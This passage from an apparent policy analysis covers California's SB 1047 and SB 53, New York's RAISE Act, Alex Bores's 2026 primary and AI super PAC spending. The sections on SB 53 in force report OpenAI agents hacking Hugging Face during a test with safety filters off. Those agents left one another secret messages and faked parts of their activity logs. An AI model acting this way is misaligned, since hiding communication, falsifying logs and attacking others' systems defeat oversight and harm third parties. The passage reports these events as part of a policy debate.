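The final text also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It counts a lightly fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" only if fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes the cheap modifications that worried both sides, although a court could still have asked whether the original model had materially enabled the harm.

Wiener argued that people could already sue a careless company and that the bill mostly put into law what the companies had promised to do. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that he called it a "commonsense measure" for this reason. Opponents could fairly answer that nobody yet knew what reasonable care meant for a frontier model. The bill required courts to consider, among other things, how a developer's safety plan compared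 with those of its competitors. This comparison would have protected a company that followed normal practice, but it would have been a weak test if the whole industry was careless.

Later events support Wiener's view of voluntary promises. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a 2026 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported SB 53. The assessment found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers.

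### The working group and the second bill

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he would seek advice from a group of experts. Li led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who then ran the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and has since joined Anthropic. In their final report, published in June 2025, they found growing evidence of risks from AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies would disclose how they managed these risks and outsiders would have ways to check. The group did not endorse a particular bill.

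Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a much smaller bill, mainly on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed it 37–0 in May. In July he added safety plans and incident reports, which his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents as drawn from the group's recommendations. He also added yearly outside audits, which the California Assembly's July 2025 analysis linked to the group's advice on third-party assessment.

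By September, the bill no longer required audits. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that Wiener weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it. Late amendments also narrowed the protection for whistleblowers, the subject of Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), gives special protection only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

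| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, and of some expensive fine-tuned models | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harm | Mass casualties or, for most harms, at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
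| Main duty | Take reasonable care, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down all copies it controls | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but developers must describe their use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
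| Fines on developers | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, for harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, officers, and contractors and advisers who work on critical harm | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Cloud providers | Must check customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | No duties |
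| Changing the thresholds | State agency, with the new board's approval | Legislature, after yearly recommendations from a state department |

In SB 53, Wiener gave up most of the SB 1047 provisions that could have stopped a company from doing something dangerous. He kept the published safety plan, incident reporting, some whistleblower protection and the plan for CalCompute.

SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 in a few places. The attorney general can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety plan even if nobody has been hurt. Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But a $1 million fine means little to a company that earns billions, and the law sets no fine for smaller frontier developers that ignore their reporting duties.

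### Why Newsom signed SB 53

The Senate passed SB 53 by 29–8 in its last vote, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, almost the same as the 30–9 vote for SB 1047. Assembly support grew from 48 votes to 59, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. Both bills had comfortable majorities, so the outcome depended on the governor.

SB 53's weaker requirements best explain why Newsom signed it. He could tell the industry that the bill imposed no audits, no shutdown requirement and no liability for releasing a dangerous model, and that it mostly made companies disclose what they were already doing. The working group also mattered, because Newsom had asked for evidence and received it from experts he had chosen. Li's role was especially useful because she had criticized SB 1047 and so was hard to dismiss as an alarmist. But expert support wasn't enough to keep outside audits in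 the bill, and Wiener had to remove them even though he had cited the group's advice when he added them.

Company positions changed too. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI opposed it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Yet the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis before the last vote, lists trade groups such as CalChamber and TechNet as opponents, but no frontier developer under its own name. A governor finds it easier to sign a bill when the companies it regulates are divided or quiet. They were quieter at least partly because the bill required less of them, so their change of position is hard to count as a separate cause.

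Federal inaction can't explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, because it left California room for a law both times. In his signing statement, he described SB 53 as a model for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. Congress had not passed one when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 either, and he mentioned that in his veto message.

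This one case shows that a bill argued mainly on catastrophic risk can win large majorities in the state with the most to lose economically. The bill's content, the expert advice and the companies' positions all changed within a year, so the case can't show how much each contributed to the outcome, or whether another governor would have signed SB 1047. Wiener also had advantages that few other state legislators have, including a safely Democratic district and colleagues used to passing his difficult bills.

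### SB 53 in force and the Hugging Face hack

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the first public complaint came within weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's safety plan called for special protections against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the group said the model had reached that risk level but lacked the protections, and OpenAI disputed the accusation. The dispute shows a problem with letting companies write their own standards, since a vague plan is harder to break.

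The larger test of SB 53 came in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safety filters to measure how well they could hack. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack, according to Mission Local. The public learned of it from the companies. At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

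Most of the law's reporting categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category exempts deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the test was designed to measure hacking, and outside investigators found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The state could have argued that the exemption did not cover this deception, though it would still have had to show that the risk of catastrophe had risen.

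Wiener said in September that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and he is probably right. The bill's definition of a safety incident included critical failures of technical controls and a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, and it did not exempt tests. But the incident would also have had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that it did. The main benefit of a duty to report would have been to inform the state within 72 hours of OpenAI learning of the hack, but the duty would not have prevented it.

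Audits might have helped more. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the group formerly called Encode Justice, argued that SB 1047 would have started mandatory audits and forced companies to do more to guard against loss of control. Outside researchers investigated the hack, but OpenAI decided what they could see. They looked at an 18-day period and agreed not to examine how well the company had handled the problem, even though it had noticed irregular activity in May. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had a legal right to the records needed to check compliance, though it is impossible to know whether one would have found the flaw in time.

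Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". There is little public evidence either way, because the state will not publish its first anonymized summary of incident reports until 2027. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, calls the law a critical first step but says California needs better reporting of serious incidents and more capacity for outside evaluation. Cuéllar co-wrote the report, so it partly assesses his own idea.

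In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. The company wanted to define these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information, which would include an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The proposal would not bring back SB 1047's audits or shutdown requirement.

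Newsom went further on September 18, ordering state agencies to recommend ways to require a shutdown ability, outside safety evaluators, independent checks of safety plans and reports of more loss-of-control incidents. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that some of these ideas were in the bill Newsom had vetoed. The recommendations were due on November 16 and could lead to a special legislative session. The order does not require any company to install a shutdown switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Still, after AI agents had done some of what the bill's critics called hypothetical, Newsom had begun to reconsider provisions he rejected in 2024.

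### Wiener's position in December 2026

Wiener's demands have grown since SB 53. In July 2026 he told KQED that he still considered the law strong but did not think the work was finished. On September 3 he joined other lawmakers in calling on companies to slow frontier AI development, but he did not support a complete pause. He told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", because anyone could already download and modify many open models, including some from other countries.

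By December 3, Wiener was a congressman-elect and wanted much stronger limits. Lotz (2026) reports in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* that he called for blocking recursive self-improvement until strong safeguards exist, if they ever do. He described self-improving AI as "the definition of loss of control". He also wanted Congress to cap the computing power used for AI research, development and training, and to direct computing toward consumer products and safety research. He called for a "real regulator" to oversee the industry and for Congress to act within its first 100 days.

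The cap goes well beyond SB 1047, which let companies train models of any size if they met its safety duties. The block on self-improvement would be a conditional pause on one kind of research, and its scope would depend on how the law defined self-improvement. Ziosi and colleagues use the term for AI that fully automates AI research. A law with that definition might take effect too late, while a looser definition could ban AI tools that programmers already use.

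Lotz reports no figure for the cap and no test for when the safeguards would be strong enough. Wiener will have to settle both as a freshman, a status that Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*, sees as an obstacle to his influence. He will also serve alongside Lofgren and Khanna, who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047.

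## Alex Bores, the RAISE Act and the New York primary

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, tried to follow Scott Wiener of California in passing a state law on frontier AI and then winning a seat in Congress. His Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law, but he lost his congressional primary in June 2026. Seven months earlier, a super PAC network funded by AI investors and executives had named him as its first target. This is the clearest case so far of announced retaliation against a champion of limits on frontier AI, but it is much less clear that the retaliation caused his defeat.

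### The act that the legislature passed

Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill in the State Senate and Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. In June 2025 it passed the Senate 58–1 and the Assembly 119–22, and no Republican senator voted against it. *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) cites a poll from that month in which 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill.

The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to any company that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for training such models. A frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The act also covered some models made by distillation, which means using a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities, with a threshold of $5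 million in computing costs. Lapowsky reports in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that this rule was meant to cover companies like DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reportedly trained its models this way.

The act aimed to prevent "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would be responsible for harm caused by someone else only if it had contributed substantially, that person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of its actions, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented the harm.

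Before deploying a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The strongest rule would have barred developers from deploying a model if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Deployment included internal use for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance, so a company could not have avoided the rule by using a dangerous model only internally.

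The developer would also have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning about it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Even if nobody was hurt, the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls, or a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested would count if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of a higher risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek a court order and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

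This made the RAISE Act much closer to SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, than to SB 53, which he signed that September.

### What the companies and the governor removed

The sponsors had already made concessions by June. TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* reports that Bores consulted OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers while redrafting the bill, and that he dropped mandatory outside audits because, he said, the industry refused to accept them. Earlier drafts also protected whistleblowers. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the final law contains neither provision.

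Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, had until December 20, 2025, to sign or veto the bill. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reports that the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator backed a lobbying campaign for a veto. In a letter quoted in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told her the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today". A group of parents asked her to sign it.

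With days to go, Hochul proposed to delete the whole text and replace it with SB 53, almost word for word. Lapowsky's sources took this as an ultimatum. The legislature still won some changes, and she signed the bill on December 19 on the understanding that lawmakers would pass an agreed replacement. They passed it in March 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

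| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Final law, in force January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as Hochul's proposal |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in computing costs | No separate rule | No separate rule |
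| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which Hochul gave her reason: the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That could justify a clearer definition of unreasonable risk, but it doesn't explain replacing a precise $100 million spending test with a revenue test. The revenue test probably exempts some Chinese developers. "They just let China off the hook," one of Lapowsky's sources said. The test also exempts a company that has built a powerful model but has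 little income so far.

Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that the changes removed key provisions the technology industry opposed. But Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had asked. Lapowsky's sources said the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. When Hochul signed the law, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed it for bringing New York largely into line with California.

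The final text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), is still stronger than SB 53 in some ways. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the program. Large developers must register with the office and pay for the program. The office can write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements. In City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

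The narrower definition of an incident may matter more than the shorter deadline. Unlike the June version, the final law copies SB 53's exemption for deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so New York could have the same trouble California had with the Hugging Face hack.

### Whether the super PAC influenced Hochul

The super PAC network Leading the Future released its first advertisement against Bores the week Hochul's proposal became public. The primary was more than six months away, which suggested to Lapowsky that the network was also trying to influence the governor. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared Hochul.

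The timing fits, but Hochul had other reasons to weaken the bill. She had blocked earlier attempts to restrict AI, and Newsom had just signed a law that she could copy and the industry could accept. She also had donors on both sides. Bores held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her campaign, and San Francisco Public Press reports that Leading the Future donated to her reelection. Sources told The American Prospect that she had delayed acting on the bill for so long to get as much as possible from both camps. Her spokesperson said donations did not affect her decisions.

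### Leading the Future names its first target

New York's 12th District covers much of Manhattan, including the Upper West Side and Upper East Side, and is overwhelmingly Democratic, so the primary effectively decides who represents it. Jerry Nadler, who had served in Congress since 1992, was retiring. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026), Bores recalls learning on November 16, 2025, that Leading the Future would spend "millions" against him. Three weeks later the figure was at least $10 million.

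Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who head Leading the Future, were open that the RAISE Act was the reason for their campaign against Bores. They called the act an example of the "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI, and said they wanted a single national framework. On the day of the primary, a spokesperson told Janssen that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong" and that Anthropic and its allies had started the spending war. The order of events contradicts the claim about who started the spending, because Leading the Future announced its campaign in November and began advertising in December, before the groups on the other side came to Bores's defense.

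Bores's spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, described the purpose differently, saying the network wanted to show every member of Congress that trying to regulate AI would mean "complete political destruction". Leading the Future did not say this publicly, but its conduct partly supports her reading. It announced its target seven months before the vote, when most people in Manhattan were not yet paying attention. An announcement that early does little to persuade them, and makes more sense as a message to other politicians or to the network's own donors.

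The network did not target Gounardes, who had sponsored the same bill. But Bores was running for an open seat in Congress and promised to work on federal AI rules there, which gave a federal super PAC a race in which to oppose him.

### The advertisements and what Bores made of them

*The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) reports that, before any of the network's advertisements against him had come out, Bores said he thought the attacks would have little to do with policy. But the first one was about AI policy, claiming that the RAISE Act was "creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". The network's affiliate Think Big paid for television, streaming and mail advertisements. Its federal filings list the cost and type of each purchase but not the message, so they don't show how many of the advertisements mentioned AI safety.

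Bores and his allies treated the attacks as an endorsement. On November 17, The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of big tech companies, congratulated him on becoming the super PAC's first target. His campaign also used the threat to ask for money. At the time of a February fundraiser in San Francisco, Cass said that "the worst people in America are spending $10 million against Alex", according to City & State (2026).

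The appeal succeeded in raising money. Quiver Quantitative's *Fundraising in New York's 12th Congressional District* shows that Bores raised about $2.2 million in one quarter, twice as much as Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, and more than three times as much as Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. But only 16% of Bores's donations came from Manhattan. Many came from the West Coast technology world, where he had contacts from his earlier career, and from effective altruists, who often worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Anthropic employees had made 56 contributions by early June. This support helped the campaign, but people in California could not vote for him, and their donations made it easy for opponents to question whose candidate he was.

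### How much each side spent

Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), a tracker built from FEC filings, shows that the committee had spent $8.16 million against Bores as of December 1, 2026, less than the $10 million that Leading the Future had threatened. Much of it came late. The running total was $4.17 million on June 4, according to a snapshot in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, and $6.47 million on June 8, according to an entry in the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026).

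The total spent in support of Bores is harder to establish, because the money came through several committees and news reports counted different ones. On June 4 the tracker showed $5.5 million from three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC. Far more followed in the last three weeks. Janssen reports $10 million from Public First Action, an Anthropic-backed group, while *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports about $15 million from the Public First network. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) cites a Politico count of around $18 million, which also includes a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire.

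| Amount | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $8.16 million against Bores | Think Big, from federal filings | Transformer |
| About $10 million for Bores | Public First Action, reported on the day of the primary | Janssen |
| About $15 million for Bores | The Public First network, reported after the November elections | Stan |
| About $18 million for Bores | Super PACs linked to Anthropic, plus Larsen's | City & State |
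| $21 million for Bores | Five super PACs, according to Leading the Future | Janssen |

The $18 million figure is the best of these estimates of total super PAC spending in support of Bores. Another count of the committees with technology money reached $19.4 million. Leading the Future's $21 million is an opponent's estimate, but it is not far from the other two. Super PACs supporting Bores therefore spent more than twice as much as Think Big spent against him.

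That comparison leaves out Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor and Lasher's former boss, who supported Lasher with a $10 million contribution, Fortune (2026) reported. Bloomberg's contribution and Think Big's spending on attacks brought the major outside money that helped Lasher to about $18 million, roughly as much as the outside money for Bores. Bores therefore did not have the clear advantage that the AI totals alone suggest.

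In May the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, filed a complaint with the FEC against Think Big and its sister committee, American Mission. The commission still lacked a quorum, so it could not act on the complaint before the vote.

### The result

Lasher won on June 23 with 39% of the vote. Bores had 35%, Schlossberg 11%, the public health expert Nina Schwalbe 7%, and the lawyer George Conway, a former Republican known for his attacks on Trump, 6%. These figures are from election night, when nearly all the votes had been counted. Bores told his supporters that they had "made a mark that won't soon be forgotten".

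Leading the Future stopped the candidate it had named, but voters sent Lasher, another supporter of AI regulation, to the general election in his place. Stan reports that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and no Democrat in the Assembly, where he sits, voted against the RAISE Act. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that had taken such an interest in the race that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children.

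### Why Bores lost

One explanation is that the threat worked. Soon after the primary, Common Dreams published an opinion piece warning that the network's approach "may be working". Bores would have tied Lasher if about 2 in every 100 voters had switched from Lasher to him, and $8 million of attacks in one district could plausibly have changed that many votes.

But the attacks do not appear to have ruined Bores's standing. In April, he, Lasher, Schlossberg and Conway led the field in polls, fundraising and press coverage, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026). By June 19, after most of the hostile money had arrived, *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) described Bores and Lasher as the front-runners. Bores finished 24 points ahead of Schlossberg. Spending on his own advertising and by friendly super PACs surged in the same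 weeks as Think Big's, and may have hidden the damage. The polls therefore can't show how he would have done without AI money on either side.

Lasher's ordinary political advantages explain the result at least as well. Nadler endorsed him on February 9, and Hochul, Bloomberg and many of the district's influential Democratic clubs also supported him. Older Manhattan Democrats know and trust these names. Lasher had worked for both Nadler and Bloomberg, so he could present himself as the natural successor. Fortune noted that he had been expected to win.

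*Bores and Lasher Lead Crowded Race for Nadler's Manhattan Seat* reports that Bores had endorsements from ten unions and the state AFL-CIO, and that he and Lasher were neck and neck in the polls. But he faced a well-funded favorite backed by the retiring congressman, and a Kennedy was also running. A legislator with no AI bill could easily have lost that race.

The threat may therefore well have backfired, even though Bores lost. The attacks gave a state legislator a national profile and donors, and gave friendly super PACs a reason to spend heavily on him. Without them, he might not have come within four points of Lasher. This account seems the most convincing, although it rests partly on a guess about how well he would have done if he had not been attacked. A person quoted by Fortune pointed out that super PACs are also trying to send a signal to other politicians. Those politicians could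 conclude from this race that a legislator who writes an AI safety law may face millions of dollars in attacks but can also expect support from powerful allies.

Those allies may have lost him votes. Some people saw Bores as one AI company's candidate against another. The idea was common enough that McDermott, a local journalist, told readers of the newsletter *Reporter's Notebook* that Bores was "not AI's Manchurian Candidate". Lasher's line about the two companies suggests he thought voters disliked both sets of donors.

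However, the results are weak evidence for a general revolt against AI money. Lasher also benefited from it, since Think Big's attacks on his closest rival helped him whether or not he wanted them. Voters who wanted to reject both sides could have chosen Schlossberg, Schwalbe or Conway, but those three together won only about 24%. Some voters may well have disliked Bores's donors and ignored Lasher's indirect help, because advertisements for Bores made his connection to the AI fight much easier to see.

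## Who paid for the campaigns for and against AI regulation

Leading the Future and Public First, the two networks that fought over Bores, also spent on dozens of other candidates in 2026. Meta, the owner of Facebook, spent separately on state elections. Campaign finance filings show most of this spending, but they identify Leading the Future's donors much more fully than Public First's.

### Leading the Future

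Leading the Future launched in August 2025, planning to spend $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that it would help friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding back the AI industry. Its main aim is a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. It took its methods from Fairshake, a super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model, in which an industry builds a huge fund, punishes candidates who oppose the rules it wants, and gives money to allies in both parties.

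Four people gave almost all the money. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile based on FEC filings, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Each gave half in August 2025 and half in February 2026. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each in September 2025. Donors of much smaller amounts include the investor Ron Conway, the AI search company Perplexity and, according to NOTUS, Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir.

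The lead committee passes most of its money to two others, Think Big, which supports Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that each had received about $20 million by early November. In mid-October, a fourth committee, Building the Future, began advertising for supporters of data centers. The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which campaigns on issues and does not have to name its donors. It says it has signed up more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the nonprofit had spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to recruit them, or about a dollar each.

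OpenAI itself is not among the main donors. Transformer's list, which covers filings through March 2026, includes the Brockmans as individuals. Sledge also counts OpenAI's investors among the backers, so OpenAI has ties to the network, but the network does not represent the company. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reports. Some current and former OpenAI employees gave to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that two Democratic operatives formed in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026).

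### Public First

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, lead Public First, which they announced in November 2025. Its central nonprofit, Public First Action, funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and Public First PAC, which works with both parties.

When it made its first donation in February, Anthropic (2026) listed the group's priorities as transparency rules for frontier companies, a strong federal framework, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules on AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks. Public First opposes preemption unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. A pause is not on the list, so a legislator who wanted one could not count on either network.

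Anthropic gave the group $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the group could not use either donation to influence an election. This restriction probably matters less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can pay for the group's public education and policy work, which frees other donors' money for campaigns.

Most of Public First Action's donors other than Anthropic are unknown, and the nonprofit does not have to name them. On June 30, a week after the Bores primary, it said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

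The super PACs must name people who give to them directly. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $1 million from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in May 2026 and almost $2.2 million from five other Anthropic employees in June. But the super PACs got most of their money from the nonprofit, which hides its original source. The network therefore discloses less about its funding than its opponent does, even though it campaigns for transparency.

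### Meta's state committees

Meta put $65 million into committees that support state candidates. The largest of the four it names is the American Technology Excellence Project. Republican strategist Brian Baker runs it with a Democratic consulting firm, and he said states needed legislators "who will champion our tech future" (Quartz (2025)).

Meta later took back some of the money. The American Technology Excellence Project returned $22 million of the $45 million it had received, in refunds made in July and August, according to a New York Times report cited in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). Meta's California committee returned $3 million of its $20 million. Meta called these refunds "adjustments" and did not explain them.

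Meta and Google also set up a $10 million committee for legislative races in California. Johnson and Kimelman (2026), in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, calculate that technology interests supplied at least 20% of the money outside groups raised for those races. This spending matters to American legislators who champion limits on frontier AI because state legislatures passed the only binding US laws written for it. But the spending is a poor measure of opposition to those laws, because Meta was also concerned about data centers and many other state bills.

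### Totals for the 2026 cycle

The broadest count comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White. It put AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The two main networks spent about $61 million of this, according to the figures below. The rest probably came from smaller committees, such as those that helped Bores, and from Public First's spending in the last weeks.

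| Group | Raised | Spent | Date of figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI super PACs, federal races | $107 million | $55.5 million | August 2026 | Jenkins |
| All AI super PACs, federal races | No figure | $79 million across 68 seats | November 5, 2026 | Stan |
| Leading the Future's super PACs | $80.8 million | $37.3 million in 50 races | Shortly after the November election | Citation Needed |
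| Public First's super PACs | $12.9 million, without much of the nonprofit's money | $23.3 million in 14 races | October 2026 | Citation Needed |
| Public First Action (nonprofit) | More than $80 million, by its own count | No figure | June 30, 2026 | Axios |
| Meta's state committees | $65 million, less $25 million in refunds | No figure | October 2026 | Anastasakos |

Leading the Future has claimed much more than the table shows. In April it announced that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), while Koltai puts the total at $125 million. The filings fit a lower figure better. The lead committee took in about $75 million and had spent about $52 million by early November, which would leave about $23 million. Stan reports that the network ended the cycle with just over $20 million. The higher figures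 probably include pledges, and Brockman reportedly canceled a pledge of a further $25 million.

### Primaries, safe seats and attacks

Both networks spent most of their money early. Sledge found that they put $50.7 million into primaries, $21.3 million of it on the fight over Bores. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, though its latest filing showed $34 million in cash.

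The final share for contested races was probably above 5%, because Leading the Future spent about $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican in a competitive Senate race in South Carolina. Stan still puts the network's general-election total at only about $10 million and says most of the seats were safe.

A campaign finance researcher told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI. Meta's refunds and Brockman's canceled donation fit this explanation. But the networks also had an ordinary reason to stay out of close general elections. Those races decide which party controls Congress, so a group that wants allies in both parties makes enemies by taking sides. Spending on a primary in a safe seat avoids this problem, and the same money has more effect there.

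Supporting a candidate who is going to win anyway can also be worthwhile, since the legislator may remember who helped. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto super PACs spread small sums across such races to reward loyalty and improve their own win rates.

According to the filings, the networks spent much more supporting candidates than opposing them. Leading the Future spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.3 million supporting Democrats. It spent $8.2 million opposing Democrats, almost all of it against Bores, and nothing opposing Republicans. Public First spent about $22 million supporting candidates and $838,000 opposing them, most of it against a Republican in one Florida primary.

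A legislator who looked only at the filings would therefore see just one champion of AI limits under heavy attack. That could mean the risk is small, that few other champions ran in races where an attack might have worked, or that one example was enough to deter others.

### What the advertisements talked about

Researchers at the Tech Oversight Project had collected more than 175 of the advertisements by August, and they told Jenkins that most did not discuss AI. The group is a critic of the industry, but Koltai's study of more than 300 online video campaigns also found that the advertisements often left AI out.

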